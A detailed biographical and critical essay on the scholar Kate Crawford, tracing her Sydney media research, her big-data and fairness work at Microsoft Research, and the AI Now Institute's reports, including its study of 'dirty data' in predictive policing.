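# Kate Crawford's career: Sydney media scholarship, Microsoft Research, AI Now and USC

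## Training and early research in Sydney

Kate Crawford, born in 1974, is an Australian scholar of the social and political effects of artificial intelligence and a professor at the University of Southern California. She co-founded a research institute on the subject in New York and worked for years at Microsoft, a company in the industry she criticises. Much of the debate about AI now concerns questions she pressed about where a system's data and labour come from and who is harmed when it goes wrong.

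Crawford's doctorate is in media studies, the academic study of how people make, use and govern media. Much of her later work belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society shapes science and technology and how they shape society in turn. An engineer might ask how often a traffic camera misreads number plates, and an STS scholar would also ask who chose the street where it was installed. Machine learning systems learn patterns from training data, such as a million labelled photographs. People select these examples and often write the labels, so a media scholar can study their choices. Crawford has written mostly about existing systems, whereas researchers who worry about superintelligence ask how people could keep control of a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

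### Music, journalism and a doctorate

Crawford started out in Canberra's electronic music scene, where she and Nicole Skeltys formed the duo B(if)tek and released three albums between 1998 and 2003. Their single "Bedrock" was nominated for best dance release at the 1999 ARIA Awards, the Australian record industry's prizes, but lost to Josh Abrahams's "Sweet Distorted Holiday" (State Library Victoria, *Meet Kate Crawford*, 2024). In State Library Victoria's *Mapping planetary AI*, the host who introduced her lecture at the library recalled listening to B(if)tek as an engineering student and remembered the music as being about how technology shapes minds and cultures. Crawford has also made this link, describing her music as creative practice joined to "a set of much larger concerns". Both remarks were made public around a lecture on AI, so hindsight may have made the link seem neater than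 it was.

She also co-founded an independent label, Deluxe Mood Recordings, and worked as a journalist in Australia and the United States, according to Campus Review's *Humanities honour goes to UNSW media researcher*. Her journalism influenced her scholarship, in which she quotes newspaper columnists about as readily as philosophers.

Crawford earned her doctorate in media studies at the University of Sydney and then became a lecturer there, according to *Kate Crawford*, a profile by Advance, a network for Australians abroad. The year of her doctorate is less certain. In 2008 she won the Max Crawford Medal, a prize for early-career humanities scholars. The current rules, in the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Max Crawford Medal*, normally require a nominee's doctorate to be no more than five years old. If a similar rule applied in 2008, she received hers in 2003 or later, but the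 rule allows exceptions, so a university record would be better evidence.

### The charge of refusing to grow up

Crawford was still in Sydney's media and communications department when Macmillan published *Adult Themes: Rewriting the Rules of Adulthood* in 2006. In it she disputed a complaint then common in the press, that people in their twenties and thirties were dodging marriage, mortgages and steady careers in favour of iPods. Columnists had coined "kidult" and "adultescent" for such people. According to the publisher's summary on Microsoft's *Adult Themes* page, she argued that work, housing and family life had changed, and that the old picture of a wedding ring and a job for life no longer matched how a growing number of Australians lived.

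To make that case, she examined the history of how Australians had bought property, worked, formed families, voted and spent their leisure, according to her statement quoted by the blog Happy Antipodean (2006) when the book won a prize. An unsourced online claim that the book grew out of her doctoral thesis remains unconfirmed, as neither the publisher's summary nor the quoted statement mentions a thesis.

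Three years later, during the financial crisis, she returned to the argument in *Adult responsibility in insecure times*, an essay for the British journal *Soundings* (Crawford, 2009). She begins with the views she disputes. Frank Furedi thought adult identity was emptying out. The Australian social researcher Hugh Mackay described a generation that wanted to keep its options open, and the Canadian sociologist James Côté wrote of "arrested adulthood", which he blamed on too little social pressure to grow up. Crawford objects that such critics measure maturity by permanent work and a conventional family. She argues that this standard comes from the decades after the Second World War, when jobs were plentiful and house values kept rising, and that even then only a privileged few could meet it.

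She then asks why so few scholars had examined adulthood itself. The word first appeared in 1870 and became common only in the early twentieth century. There are many studies of childhood and youth, but researchers mostly took the adult for granted as the standard for judging everyone else. Crawford uses the French critic Roland Barthes's term "exnomination" for the way a dominant group goes unnamed. She argues that whiteness and maleness had long gone unnamed in the same way. Children, the elderly and now kidults have to account for themselves by comparison with "normal" adults and are always judged inferior.

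Crawford's best evidence is housing. In the 1950s, Robert Menzies's conservative government believed that owning a home would make workers lose interest in communism, and it sold public housing into private hands. Once buying counts as the responsible choice, renting looks like a personal failing, which suits governments that don't want to pay for public housing. After the crash, people who had followed the newspapers' advice and borrowed heavily were losing their homes, while, as Crawford puts it, "at least those kidults who bought iPods still own their iPods."

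She discusses work and family more briefly. She argues that a recession makes permanent jobs scarcer, so tying adult status to them puts more people under strain, and that the emphasis on marriage and children ignores the many kinds of household that already exist. In her conclusion, she extends the argument beyond young people. Banks had designed loans that kept borrowers ignorant of their risk, regulators had failed to supervise the banks, and individual prudence could not have fixed that. She wants an idea of adult responsibility that people share and that extends to strangers abroad and the environment.

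The history seriously weakens the complaint, because it shows how local and recent the "traditional" adult is. The essay is weaker on young adults themselves. Crawford quotes columnists and theorists but gives no figures on wages, rents or the age at which people marry, so readers cannot tell how much of the delay is due to choice and how much to lack of money. At times she also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile, that the economy has locked kidults out and that their restlessness may point to a better way of being adult. Côté could accept all of Crawford's account of Menzies and still hold that drifting is bad for young adults.

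*Adulthood*, a sociology article, lists her book among the work of a "notable few" who ask what young people are supposed to be growing into. The book also won the individual prize in the 2006 Manning Clark House National Cultural Awards, while the group prize went to the creators of the online Australian Dictionary of Biography, as Books+Publishing reported in *Manning Clark House awards*. Happy Antipodean lists Ken Inglis's history of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation on the shortlist and gives an honourable mention to Chris Masters's *Jonestown*, about the radio host Alan Jones.

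### Phones, panics and the University of New South Wales

Crawford had moved to the University of New South Wales (UNSW) by 2008. According to Advance, she became associate professor and deputy director of its Journalism and Media Research Centre. Her best-known Australian article, from August 2009, lists her at the University of Sydney on the title page but at UNSW in the contributor's note. The Center for the Humanities' undated biography, *Kate Crawford*, lists her at both UNSW and Microsoft Research. The University of Sydney later made her an honorary professor.

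Crawford won the Max Crawford Medal while she was at UNSW. At the time, the academy awarded it every second year for research that helps a general audience understand the humanities. Campus Review reported that she won it for a body of work that included *Adult Themes*. The medal is named after the historian R. M. Crawford, who was not related to her.

By then Crawford had extended her kidult argument to gadgets. She and her UNSW colleague Gerard Goggin studied how advertisers and newspapers portrayed young people with mobile phones and iPods. In *Handsome devils* (2008), they identified two contradictory fears, that young people wearing earphones have cut themselves off from society and that young people are too dependent on their contacts to get free of them. An advertisement by the phone company Telstra from March 2007 shows five people on their phones with their clothes stitched together.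 Telstra meant it as a cheerful joke about connection, but Crawford and Goggin saw people "trapped, tied and literally strung up".

Crawford and Goggin explain the contradiction as a moral panic, in which the press and authorities defend the existing order by turning a group into "folk devils". Adults also used phones heavily, but the alarm focused on young people because societies project their worries about change onto youth. Research on actual use suggested that phones mostly just gave young people extra ways to keep in touch. Crawford and Goggin relied on a small set of advertisements and articles and did no fieldwork of their own, so they could show that the two fears existed but not how widely people held them.

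### From lurking to listening

Crawford next studied attention, using Twitter, then three years old, as her main example. *Following you* (Crawford, 2009) opens with the term "lurkers", which internet researchers in the 1990s used for people who read a forum without posting. Some compared lurkers to passive television viewers, others to freeloaders who drain a community. Yet by the estimates she cites, over 90 per cent of an online community posts lightly or not at all. She blames the neglect of this majority on a picture of the internet as a place for speaking up, in which quiet people seem to be doing nothing. She associates this picture with *Wired* magazine and American libertarians such as John Perry Barlow.

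Crawford bases her case for a new word on what those quiet people do. Later studies had found that they log in, keep track of what others write and take nothing away from the people who post. They also provide an audience, and she argues that without one there would be little disclosure of any kind. Other researchers had already tried kinder labels, such as "peripheral participants" and "non-public participants". Crawford objects that both define people by what they are not, whereas "listening" describes something they do. The word also applies to people who post, since everyone online alternates between talking and paying attention.

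Her example for individuals is what she calls background listening. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, had asked his 12,000 Twitter followers why they used the service, and was surprised by how often they compared it to radio. Crawford argues that people follow a Twitter feed much as they leave a radio on while cleaning the house, tuning in when something catches their attention, and that the trivia in the feed slowly builds a sense of closeness. Radio had also raised the same worries about distraction. Critics in the 1930s feared that half-attentive listeners would be easily swayed by propaganda, and the philosopher Theodor Adorno was concerned that background radio could impair digestion.

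People expect politicians to answer them. Crawford calls hearing and replying "reciprocal listening" and judges three leaders by that standard. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign sent out news of rallies and did not reply to followers. Kevin Rudd, Australia's prime minister, mostly posted announcements. Gordon Brown's office in London publicly answered many direct questions. But a politician's staff often write the messages, and then nobody can be sure the politician has heard anything. She calls this "delegated listening" and likens it to ventriloquism.

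Companies also delegated, and some paid outside firms to post for them. Dell took the more laborious approach of running more than 130 Twitter feeds, each assigned to a particular employee. Crawford introduces the term "labour of listening" for this kind of work. Employees of companies, charities and university departments commonly ran such accounts without being paid for it, and their work was undervalued as long as listening was. Their employers got cheap customer support and something like a giant focus group.

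The "disciplines" in her subtitle are the expectations that a worker will answer customers promptly, keep up with friends and family from the same desk, and never stay away too long. Crawford attributes the strain to software that makes it possible to attend to thousands of people when workers have neither the time nor the physical capacity to do so.

The paper's evidence is limited to other people's studies, press reports and a few Twitter accounts, and Crawford concedes that nobody knew how much politicians took in. Its central metaphor, "listening", is also very broad. It covers both a friend who skims someone's posts and a company that mines them, though the company's kind is close to surveillance. A blogger at The Society Pages who liked the paper raised a related doubt, asking whether neoliberalism, the market-centred politics of recent decades, had co-opted sound as a metaphor. The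 idea lasted nonetheless. The editor of *The Sound Studies Reader* reprinted the paper in 2012, and when Elizabeth Anne Watkins asked in *Any research on "following" on platforms?* (2018) where to begin, a fellow member of an internet researchers' mailing list recommended it as "widely cited".

### What carried over

Several of these habits recur in Crawford's later work. She continued to question metaphors that people use without noticing. The epigraph to *Listening, not Lurking* (2011) is Buckminster Fuller's joke that we are prisoners of our metaphors, and in "Seeing without knowing" (2016) she and Mike Ananny questioned the ideal of transparency, the hope that looking inside an algorithm is enough to hold someone accountable for it. Her interest in who gets to label whom, which began with kidults and lurkers, returns in "Excavating AI" (2019), her study with the artist Trevor Paglen of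 the images in training data. She had written about the employee minding a Dell account, and in "Anatomy of an AI System" (2018) she and Vladan Joler map the labour of many more workers, along with the data and raw materials, behind an Amazon Echo speaker. She also still uses old technology to calm panic about new technology. A 2015 article on fitness trackers, written with Jessa Lingel and Tero Karppi, goes back a hundred years to the weighing scale.

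In 2009, when Facebook had just begun to let companies put questions to selected users, Crawford noted in a footnote that this made the site an enormously powerful database for market research. By 2012, when she published "Critical Questions for Big Data" with danah boyd, such databases had become her main subject.

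## Microsoft Research and the critique of big data

### Cambridge, then New York

On 12 January 2012, Microsoft announced that Crawford would become a principal researcher at Microsoft Research (MSR), its research division, whose staff publish academic work. The communication scholar Nancy Baym and the anthropologist Mary L. Gray were to join the same laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Microsoft (2012), the laboratory's director, Jennifer Chayes, wanted social scientists and computer scientists to work together and expected the new team's research to inform the company's product developers.

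The newcomers joined danah boyd, a social media researcher who writes her name in lower case and had worked at MSR since January 2009. The visiting scholars, postdocs and interns she had brought in formed a loose network that came to be known as the Social Media Collective, as she recounted in the group's *Nancy Baym, Kate Crawford, Mary L. Gray to Join Microsoft Research* (2012).

Advance attributes Crawford's move to Microsoft to her interest in machine learning. Microsoft's announcement describes her fieldwork in Australia and India on how people of different generations and incomes used phones and social media, but doesn't mention an interest in machine learning. In Crawford's publication list, titles about big data begin in 2012 and titles about AI in 2016, so AI probably became her main subject only after she joined the company.

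Microsoft announced a New York laboratory in May 2012, with 14 researchers from Yahoo (The Next Web, *New Microsoft Research lab in New York*, 2012). A 2013 conference biography still placed Crawford in New England, but a job notice of 1 May 2014, which Clark (2014) forwarded to a mailing list, placed her and boyd in New York. In *A very exciting announcement!*, Baym (2015) named both among the Collective's permanent core.

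In these years Crawford was also a visiting professor at the Center for Civic Media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the institute's own page confirms, and a senior fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute. She had both titles by 2013, and a 2016 conference biography still lists them, but the exact start and end dates are uncertain.

### Six provocations

Crawford and boyd wrote their critique of big data before Microsoft announced Crawford's hiring. They presented a first version, *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011), at the Oxford Internet Institute that September, and a journal received the full article in December. But boyd already worked for Microsoft, they thanked the Social Media Collective in the article, and its copyright line names Microsoft.

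In *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), boyd and Crawford argue that "big data" is a poor name because size is not what matters. All the tweets on a topic may amount to less data than an old census. The paper defines big data as a combination of technology, analysis and mythology. The technology is the computing power to gather, link and compare large datasets, and the analysis is the search for patterns that can support economic, social, technical or legal claims. The mythology is the widespread belief that large datasets offer a higher form of knowledge, with an aura of truth and objectivity. Including this belief in the definition lets boyd and Crawford criticize the hype without criticizing statistics. It also slightly biases the definition in favor of their critique, since a careful analyst who doesn't hold the belief hardly fits it.

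Their six provocations are:

1. Big data changes what counts as knowledge. Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, had written that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and nobody would need theories of human behaviour. Crawford and boyd reply that tools steer research. Old posts on Twitter and Facebook were hard to search, for instance, so researchers mostly studied recent events.
2. Claims to objectivity are misleading. Someone has to decide which variables to keep when cleaning the data. Huge datasets also contain chance patterns, such as a strong correlation between the S&P 500 stock index and butter production in Bangladesh.
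3. Bigger data are not always better data. Millions of records can still be unrepresentative, while a study of a single vault inspector at a hydroelectric company taught researchers something new about how blue-collar workers use information.
4. Data lose meaning out of context. Phone records may show that a worker spends more time with colleagues than with her spouse, but not that she cares more about her colleagues.
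5. Data can be accessible and still be unethical to use. In 2006 a Harvard group began collecting the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students without their knowledge. It later released the data as anonymous, and other researchers found that they could undo part of the anonymity.
6. Limited access creates new divides. Companies decide who sees their data, so outsiders can't check the work of insiders, and researchers who depend on a company may avoid questions it would dislike.

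Twitter is their most detailed example. Suppose a researcher counts the tweets that mention an election to measure how much the public cares about it. Collecting ten times as many tweets would not fix the problems with this count. It leaves out people who don't use Twitter. One person may run several accounts, several people may share one, and software runs others. By Twitter's own figures, 40 per cent of active users signed in only to read, so the count also misses the "listeners" Crawford had written about in 2009. A handful of companies had the full public stream, but most researchers got about 10 per cent or 1 per cent of it, without knowing how Twitter chose the sample.

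A survey statistician would have known most of this, and Crawford and boyd admit that some of the pitfalls may seem obvious to social scientists. But they were also addressing computer scientists who had begun to study society without that training. They don't estimate how many published studies made these mistakes, so the article is more useful as a checklist than as an assessment of the field. Their point about size also needs qualifying today, because developers have since made AI systems far more capable, partly by training them on far more data. However, a larger collection of tweets still doesn't represent people who never tweet, even if it helps make a system more capable.

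### The customer who never told the shop

Crawford next turned to what companies infer from such data. She and Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, circulated *Big Data and Due Process* as a working paper in October 2013, and the *Boston College Law Review* published it in 2014. Crawford and Schultz (2013) explain that a "predictive privacy harm" can occur when an organisation uses data to generate personal information about someone, typically without her knowledge or consent. This information can hurt her whether or not it is correct.

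Their main example is the American retailer Target. News reports in 2012 showed that it was predicting which customers were pregnant. In a hypothetical case, a pregnant teenager buys vitamins there. She may well know that the shop records her purchases, and none of them is a secret. Target's software compares her shopping with patterns from other customers and flags her as probably pregnant, though she never told the company and it never asked. The marketing department gets her name and sends advertisements to her home, where her family may see them.

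Asking for her consent when Target collected her data would not have protected her. American privacy rules relied heavily on telling people what information a company gathers and giving them some choice about it. But Target's software inferred her pregnancy later, from purchases that looked harmless individually. When she made them, she could not have foreseen how an analyst would use the data. Combining datasets makes the problem worse. Crawford and Schultz imagine the FBI pooling local crime records and then predicting that sex offenders probably live on a particular street. Nobody could have warned the residents when the local police handed over their records, because the prediction didn't exist yet.

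So Crawford and Schultz would regulate the decision instead of the collection. They borrow from due process, the legal principle that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Crawford and Schultz want similar protection against companies that use big data to judge people:

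- Notice: an employer that buys search data from Google and Bing to predict who will do well in a job would have to tell every applicant.
- A hearing: the applicant could examine the data and the algorithm's logic, and correct mistakes.
- An impartial arbiter: a neutral body, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, would investigate complaints of bias, and could inspect the system itself where trade secrets prevented the applicant from doing so.

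Companies would also have to keep a record of the data and algorithm behind each prediction. The protections would be strongest for health and policing and weakest for advertising. Target's predictions mixed health with advertising, so they would get the stronger protection.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron had already proposed due process for automated decisions by government. Crawford and Schultz extend it to companies, which is harder because the constitutional guarantee restrains governments, and lawmakers would have to create an equivalent for private firms. They acknowledge that people can't contest housing advertisements they never saw, and suggest that public agencies audit such systems. A further difficulty is that hearings are good at catching errors, while the teenager in their own example objects to a correct prediction by Target. Notice might let her object beforehand, but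 Crawford and Schultz don't say clearly that she could stop a company from making an accurate prediction.

### FATE and two kinds of harm

At Microsoft, Crawford co-founded FATE, a research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, according to her website and a World Economic Forum biography. The founding year is uncertain. By October 2016 she was publishing with Solon Barocas and Hanna Wallach, who are also members of the group. Microsoft Research's *FATE* page describes the group's aim as developing computational techniques that are both innovative and responsible, with help from fields such as sociology, law, media studies, and science and technology studies.

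Barocas, Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Wallach presented the group's best-known distinction, between allocative and representational harms, in a 2017 conference paper, "The Problem With Bias". An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job, from a group. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts or labels a group in a demeaning or distorting way. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas. A test that measured only how resources and opportunities were distributed would have missed this harm.

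Crawford brought the distinction to a large technical audience that December, in a keynote at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in Long Beach, California. Gizmodo Australia reported her point that "bias" has a precise statistical meaning in machine learning, such as an error in estimation or an unrepresentative sample, and that researchers had paid less attention to how systems affect different groups of people. A table from her talk, reproduced in *bias i*, an online guide to algorithmic bias, describes allocative harms as immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise, a difference that matters because engineers tend to fix what they can measure.

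The two kinds of harm can overlap. If a system describes women's careers in demeaning terms and an employer relies on the descriptions, a woman can lose a job as a result. The distinction is still useful for prompting people to look for both, and other researchers soon adopted it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), for example, uses it to explain what "harm" means before tracing where harms begin in a system's development.

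### Datasheets for datasets

Some of these harms start in the training data, and people who buy or use a dataset often know little about how it was made. "Datasheets for Datasets" (2018), by Timnit Gebru, Crawford and five colleagues, proposed a remedy from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing its performance and intended use. Dataset creators would likewise answer questions about why they made the dataset, who paid for it, what it contains, who is missing from it, how they collected the data and whether the people in it agreed. They would also explain how they cleaned and labelled the data, which uses are suitable or unsuitable, how the dataset is distributed and who will correct errors later. A datasheet for the Twitter study above would have to include the fraction of tweets the researcher received and how Twitter had selected them, if this was known.

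"Datasheets for Datasets" appeared in its final form in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, in December 2021, and reported that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun trying out datasheets internally. The idea has since spread, often in a shorter form. Hugging Face, a large public repository for AI models and datasets, encourages uploaders to fill in a "dataset card", and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions datasheets among the technical documentation for high-risk systems.

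People fill in this documentation unevenly. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face in 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded, 86 per cent had every recommended section, compared with about 8 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. A full datasheet would tell outsiders the most about the training data behind the leading chatbots, but the companies that make them still disclose little about it.

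### A critic on Microsoft's payroll

Crawford has spent much of her career criticising an industry that employs her. Other scholars have attacked ties between the industry and researchers more generally. In a 2019 article for *The Intercept*, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at MIT, argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally binding restrictions. In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's. Such funding can shape research even if companies don't dictate results, by influencing which questions seem worth asking and whose careers flourish.

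A company can also intervene directly against an in-house critic. Gebru, the lead author of the datasheets paper, left Google in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

Before Crawford joined Microsoft, she and boyd warned in their sixth provocation of "chilling effects" on researchers who rely on a company's data. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to someone who relies on a company for her salary. Crawford has been open about the connection, and her Microsoft post comes first in the author's note to her article with Schultz.

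Her publications offer evidence both for and against the view that she protected Microsoft, her employer. The rules that Crawford and Schultz proposed would bind Microsoft like any other company, and their hiring example names its search engine, Bing, alongside Google. In 2019, while Microsoft was selling facial recognition, she called in *Nature* for a halt to the technology until governments regulated it. But none of the titles on her publication list, which runs to 2020, names Microsoft, while some name Amazon's Echo and Alexa, Facebook, Twitter, Grindr and the iPhone.

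One innocent explanation for that gap is that Crawford was studying social media and home gadgets, and Microsoft was a minor player in both. Titles are also a crude measure of what a work contains. Still, she has studied Amazon's speaker from the mining of its materials to its disposal, and a comparable study of a Microsoft product would be stronger evidence of independence than any general criticism of the industry. It would also help to know whether Microsoft can review her papers before publication, and whether it has ever asked her to change one.

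She kept the Microsoft post when she co-founded the AI Now Institute in 2017, and she most likely still has it. Microsoft Research listed her as a senior principal researcher in New York in September 2026. The Weizenbaum Institute (2026), a Berlin research centre, described her the same way when it announced her fellowship there in July. The Microsoft page is weak evidence on its own because its list of her publications stops in December 2021. The home page of her website named no current Microsoft post in November 2026, but it also left out her honorary professorship in Sydney. Her "About" page listed both posts in December 2025, so the omission doesn't suggest that she has left Microsoft.

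## Founding and leading the AI Now Institute

### A symposium with the White House

On 7 July 2016, Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research Group, chaired a symposium in New York called "AI Now". It was one of four workshops on the future of AI that Barack Obama's White House held that year. The local partner was New York University's Information Law Institute, where Crawford was a senior fellow. The programme focused on inequality, health, labour and ethics over the following five to ten years. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), Crawford told the audience that the underlying questions were who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks.

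According to the AI Now Institute, about 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop before the public evening session. A 25-page report followed in September. Boing Boing (2016), a technology and culture blog, highlighted its advice to involve marginalised and displaced people in overseeing AI and to recruit a more diverse group of researchers. The report also recommended amending two American laws, one against computer hacking and one against breaking digital locks on copyrighted work, to make clear that they allow independent audits. A researcher who creates fake profiles to test whether a job site shows women worse vacancies probably breaks the site's terms of use, and might fear prosecution. Participants had noted that only a handful of large organisations could afford to build and train AI systems. Outsiders who can't build a comparable system have to test the companies' own, which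 makes legal protection more important to them.

### An institute at New York University

On 15 November 2017, New York University (NYU) celebrated the opening of the AI Now Institute, a research institute with the same name as the symposium. Crawford and Whittaker founded it, and its *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) names both as the institute's leaders. They joined the faculty of NYU's engineering school, Crawford as a distinguished research professor. Crawford kept her post at Microsoft, and Whittaker kept hers at Google.

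Six NYU schools supported the institute, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. The American Civil Liberties Union partnered with the institute to help it understand which communities AI affected most. The advisory board included a California Supreme Court justice, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Crawford said AI had great potential benefits but was also starting to influence who could get insurance, whom airport staff pulled out of line and who got out of jail.

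The AI Now Institute was new more for bringing lawyers, social scientists and engineers together in one institution than for studying how AI affects society. Crawford's own group at Microsoft already worked on that subject, and a workshop on fairness in machine learning had met in New York in 2016. Gershgorn (2017) therefore exaggerated when he wrote in Quartz, in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, that there was almost no academic or corporate research on it.

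The MacArthur Foundation supported the institute's 2017 report. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, also lists the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation as funders. But it dates the institute's formation to 2007, ten years too early, so the institute's own accounts would be better evidence. The institute now takes no money from corporate donors, though it is uncertain whether it had this rule while Crawford was in charge. Such a rule would not have covered the founders' salaries from Microsoft and Google.

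### The dispute over superintelligence

Crawford had argued for this kind of research in two essays in 2016. The first, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, appeared in the New York Times shortly before the symposium. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were warning that machines smarter than people could threaten humanity's existence, and Crawford observed that such warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called the worry a distraction from discrimination in the systems that already categorised people and chose which advertisements they saw. One of her examples was Nikon camera software that wrongly detected Asian people as blinking.

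She also suggested why some people worried more about the future. In closing lines that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was an "artificially intelligent apex predator". People who already faced bias had more immediate problems. Her explanation may be right about some of these men, but it has no bearing on whether their warnings are true. Her claim about distraction is stronger, because money and attention are limited, but it holds only if concern about superintelligence reduces concern about present harms.

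The common reply is that AI can do harm now and still threaten humanity later, so both problems deserve work. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a 2024 *Jacobin* article, gives the example of Sam Bowman, an AI professor who signed a public letter about the risk of extinction. Bowman has worked on revealing and reducing algorithmic bias, and he also wants more researchers to study AI safety. Others have looked for policies that both camps could support. Independent testing before a system's release is plausibly one, since it could uncover both discrimination and dangerous abilities.

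Bowman's career shows that one person can take both concerns seriously, but it doesn't show that funders and newspapers do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim more directly in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against Crawford's claim as it applies to public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether grants for one subject reduce grants for the other.

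### What Crawford and Calo proposed

Crawford wrote the other essay, "There is a blind spot in AI research", with the law professor Ryan Calo, and *Nature* published it in October 2016. Crawford and Calo still thought that fears about the future were distracting researchers, but they were more conciliatory and counted thought experiments about superintelligence as a valuable way to study AI. The "blind spot" they described was that hospitals and courts were already using AI, but there was no agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. They noted that even many researchers who dismissed superintelligence supported putting barely tested systems into such places, so fear of superintelligence can't fully explain the neglect.

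They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica as evidence of present harm. It examined software that American judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and found that the software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as white ones. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true if the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, so part of the dispute is about which kind of fairness matters more.

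Crawford and Calo found the existing responses to such problems useful but inadequate. Companies mostly followed the law and fixed faults after complaints, as Google did with its photo software. Some designers asked likely users about their values, but this usually assumed the system would be built. Philosophers debated whom a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable crash, but that debate gave little help in deciding how safe the car must be before it goes on the road, or whether the money would do more good in public transport.

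They proposed adding "social-systems analysis", which would examine how a system affects everyone involved at each stage, from conception and design to use and regulation. Their best example is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It treated patients with asthma as safe to send home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had automatically sent patients with asthma to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training data as people who needed further care. An analyst who studied the hospital's guidelines as well as its data would have had a better chance of noticing the error. Computer scientists did find it, though, by using a model that people could read, so technical work can catch some of these problems too.

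The proposal's main weakness is its scope. Nobody can think through every possible effect on every party, and Crawford and Calo don't explain how analysts should choose which to examine or who could stop a system that did badly.

### From reports to rules

The institute tried to turn this programme into policy, mainly through annual reports with recommendations for governments and companies. Crawford and Whittaker wrote the 2017 report with Alex Campolo and Madelyn Sanfilippo. Its boldest recommendation was that public bodies responsible for criminal justice, health, welfare and education immediately stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. The AI Now Institute (2017) wanted them to use systems open to validation, auditing or public review, but left them to work out how much access would be enough.

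*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Dillon Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, proposed a procedure modelled on environmental reviews. A public agency would disclose a system it planned to use and give outside experts access to evaluate its effects. The same year, the AI Now Institute urged governments to expand the powers of agencies that already regulated particular sectors. A health regulator, for example, would oversee medical AI because it already knows how hospitals work.

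The institute also co-published "Anatomy of an AI System" and continued to widen its range of subjects. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) covered employers' use of AI to control workers, AI's effects on the climate and software said to recognise emotions.

### Dirty data

The institute's legal research most clearly demonstrated the method Crawford and Calo had proposed. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, or who will commit or suffer it, mostly from police records. But if officers stop people unlawfully or plant evidence, the records partly reflect police misconduct. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) investigated whether such records could be reaching the software. They call data "dirty" if corrupt, biased or unlawful policing has shaped it. Their examples include arrests of innocent people and crime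 figures manipulated by commanders.

Rashida Richardson, the institute's director of policy research, and her co-authors used public documents to select 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive software while under an official investigation, court-monitored settlement or similar agreement concerning corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They then compared the period of misconduct with what they could learn about the software and its data. In Seattle, for instance, federal investigators found a pattern of excessive force between 2009 and 2011, and the police used software that drew on crime data going back to 2008.

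In nine of the 13 jurisdictions, police records from periods of misconduct were available to train or inform the software. The evidence was unclear for Baltimore, Ferguson, Maricopa County and Milwaukee.

Chicago is their strongest case. In 2015, the ACLU of Illinois reported that many of the city's police stops were unlawful and that these disproportionately affected Black residents. A federal investigation of records from 2011 to 2016 found unconstitutional use of force and cases in which video contradicted officers' reports. Since 2012, Chicago police had used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Its eight variables included gang affiliation and previous arrests for drugs, weapons and violence. Most of the variables were based on arrests rather than convictions, so a wrongful arrest could raise someone's score even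 if a court later cleared them.

The version of the list that became public in 2017 contained 398,684 people. Fifty-six per cent of the city's Black men under 30 had a score. More than a third of the people on the list had no record of being arrested or being a crime victim, yet almost 70 per cent of that group had high risk scores. This is strong evidence that the list was unreliable, but dirty data doesn't explain it well, because a wrongful arrest can't have raised the score of someone police never arrested.

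A study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that an early version of the list did not reduce gun violence. Crawford and Calo had already cited the study in 2016. People on the list were 50 per cent more likely than similar people off it to have at least one recorded street stop in the following year. Most officers had received no guidance on what to do with the list, so they approached the people on it more often. This contact creates more police records, which can seem to justify more policing of the same people and places. Richardson and colleagues call this a "confirmation feedback loop". Chicago's police retired the list in November 2019.

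Some companies claimed to avoid the problem by using cleaner data. PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, used only the type, place and time of reported crimes, and excluded drug offences and traffic citations. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers also use discretion in deciding what to record as a crime. Police in Los Angeles, for example, misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The department later worked with PredPol, although there is no evidence that PredPol used those records.

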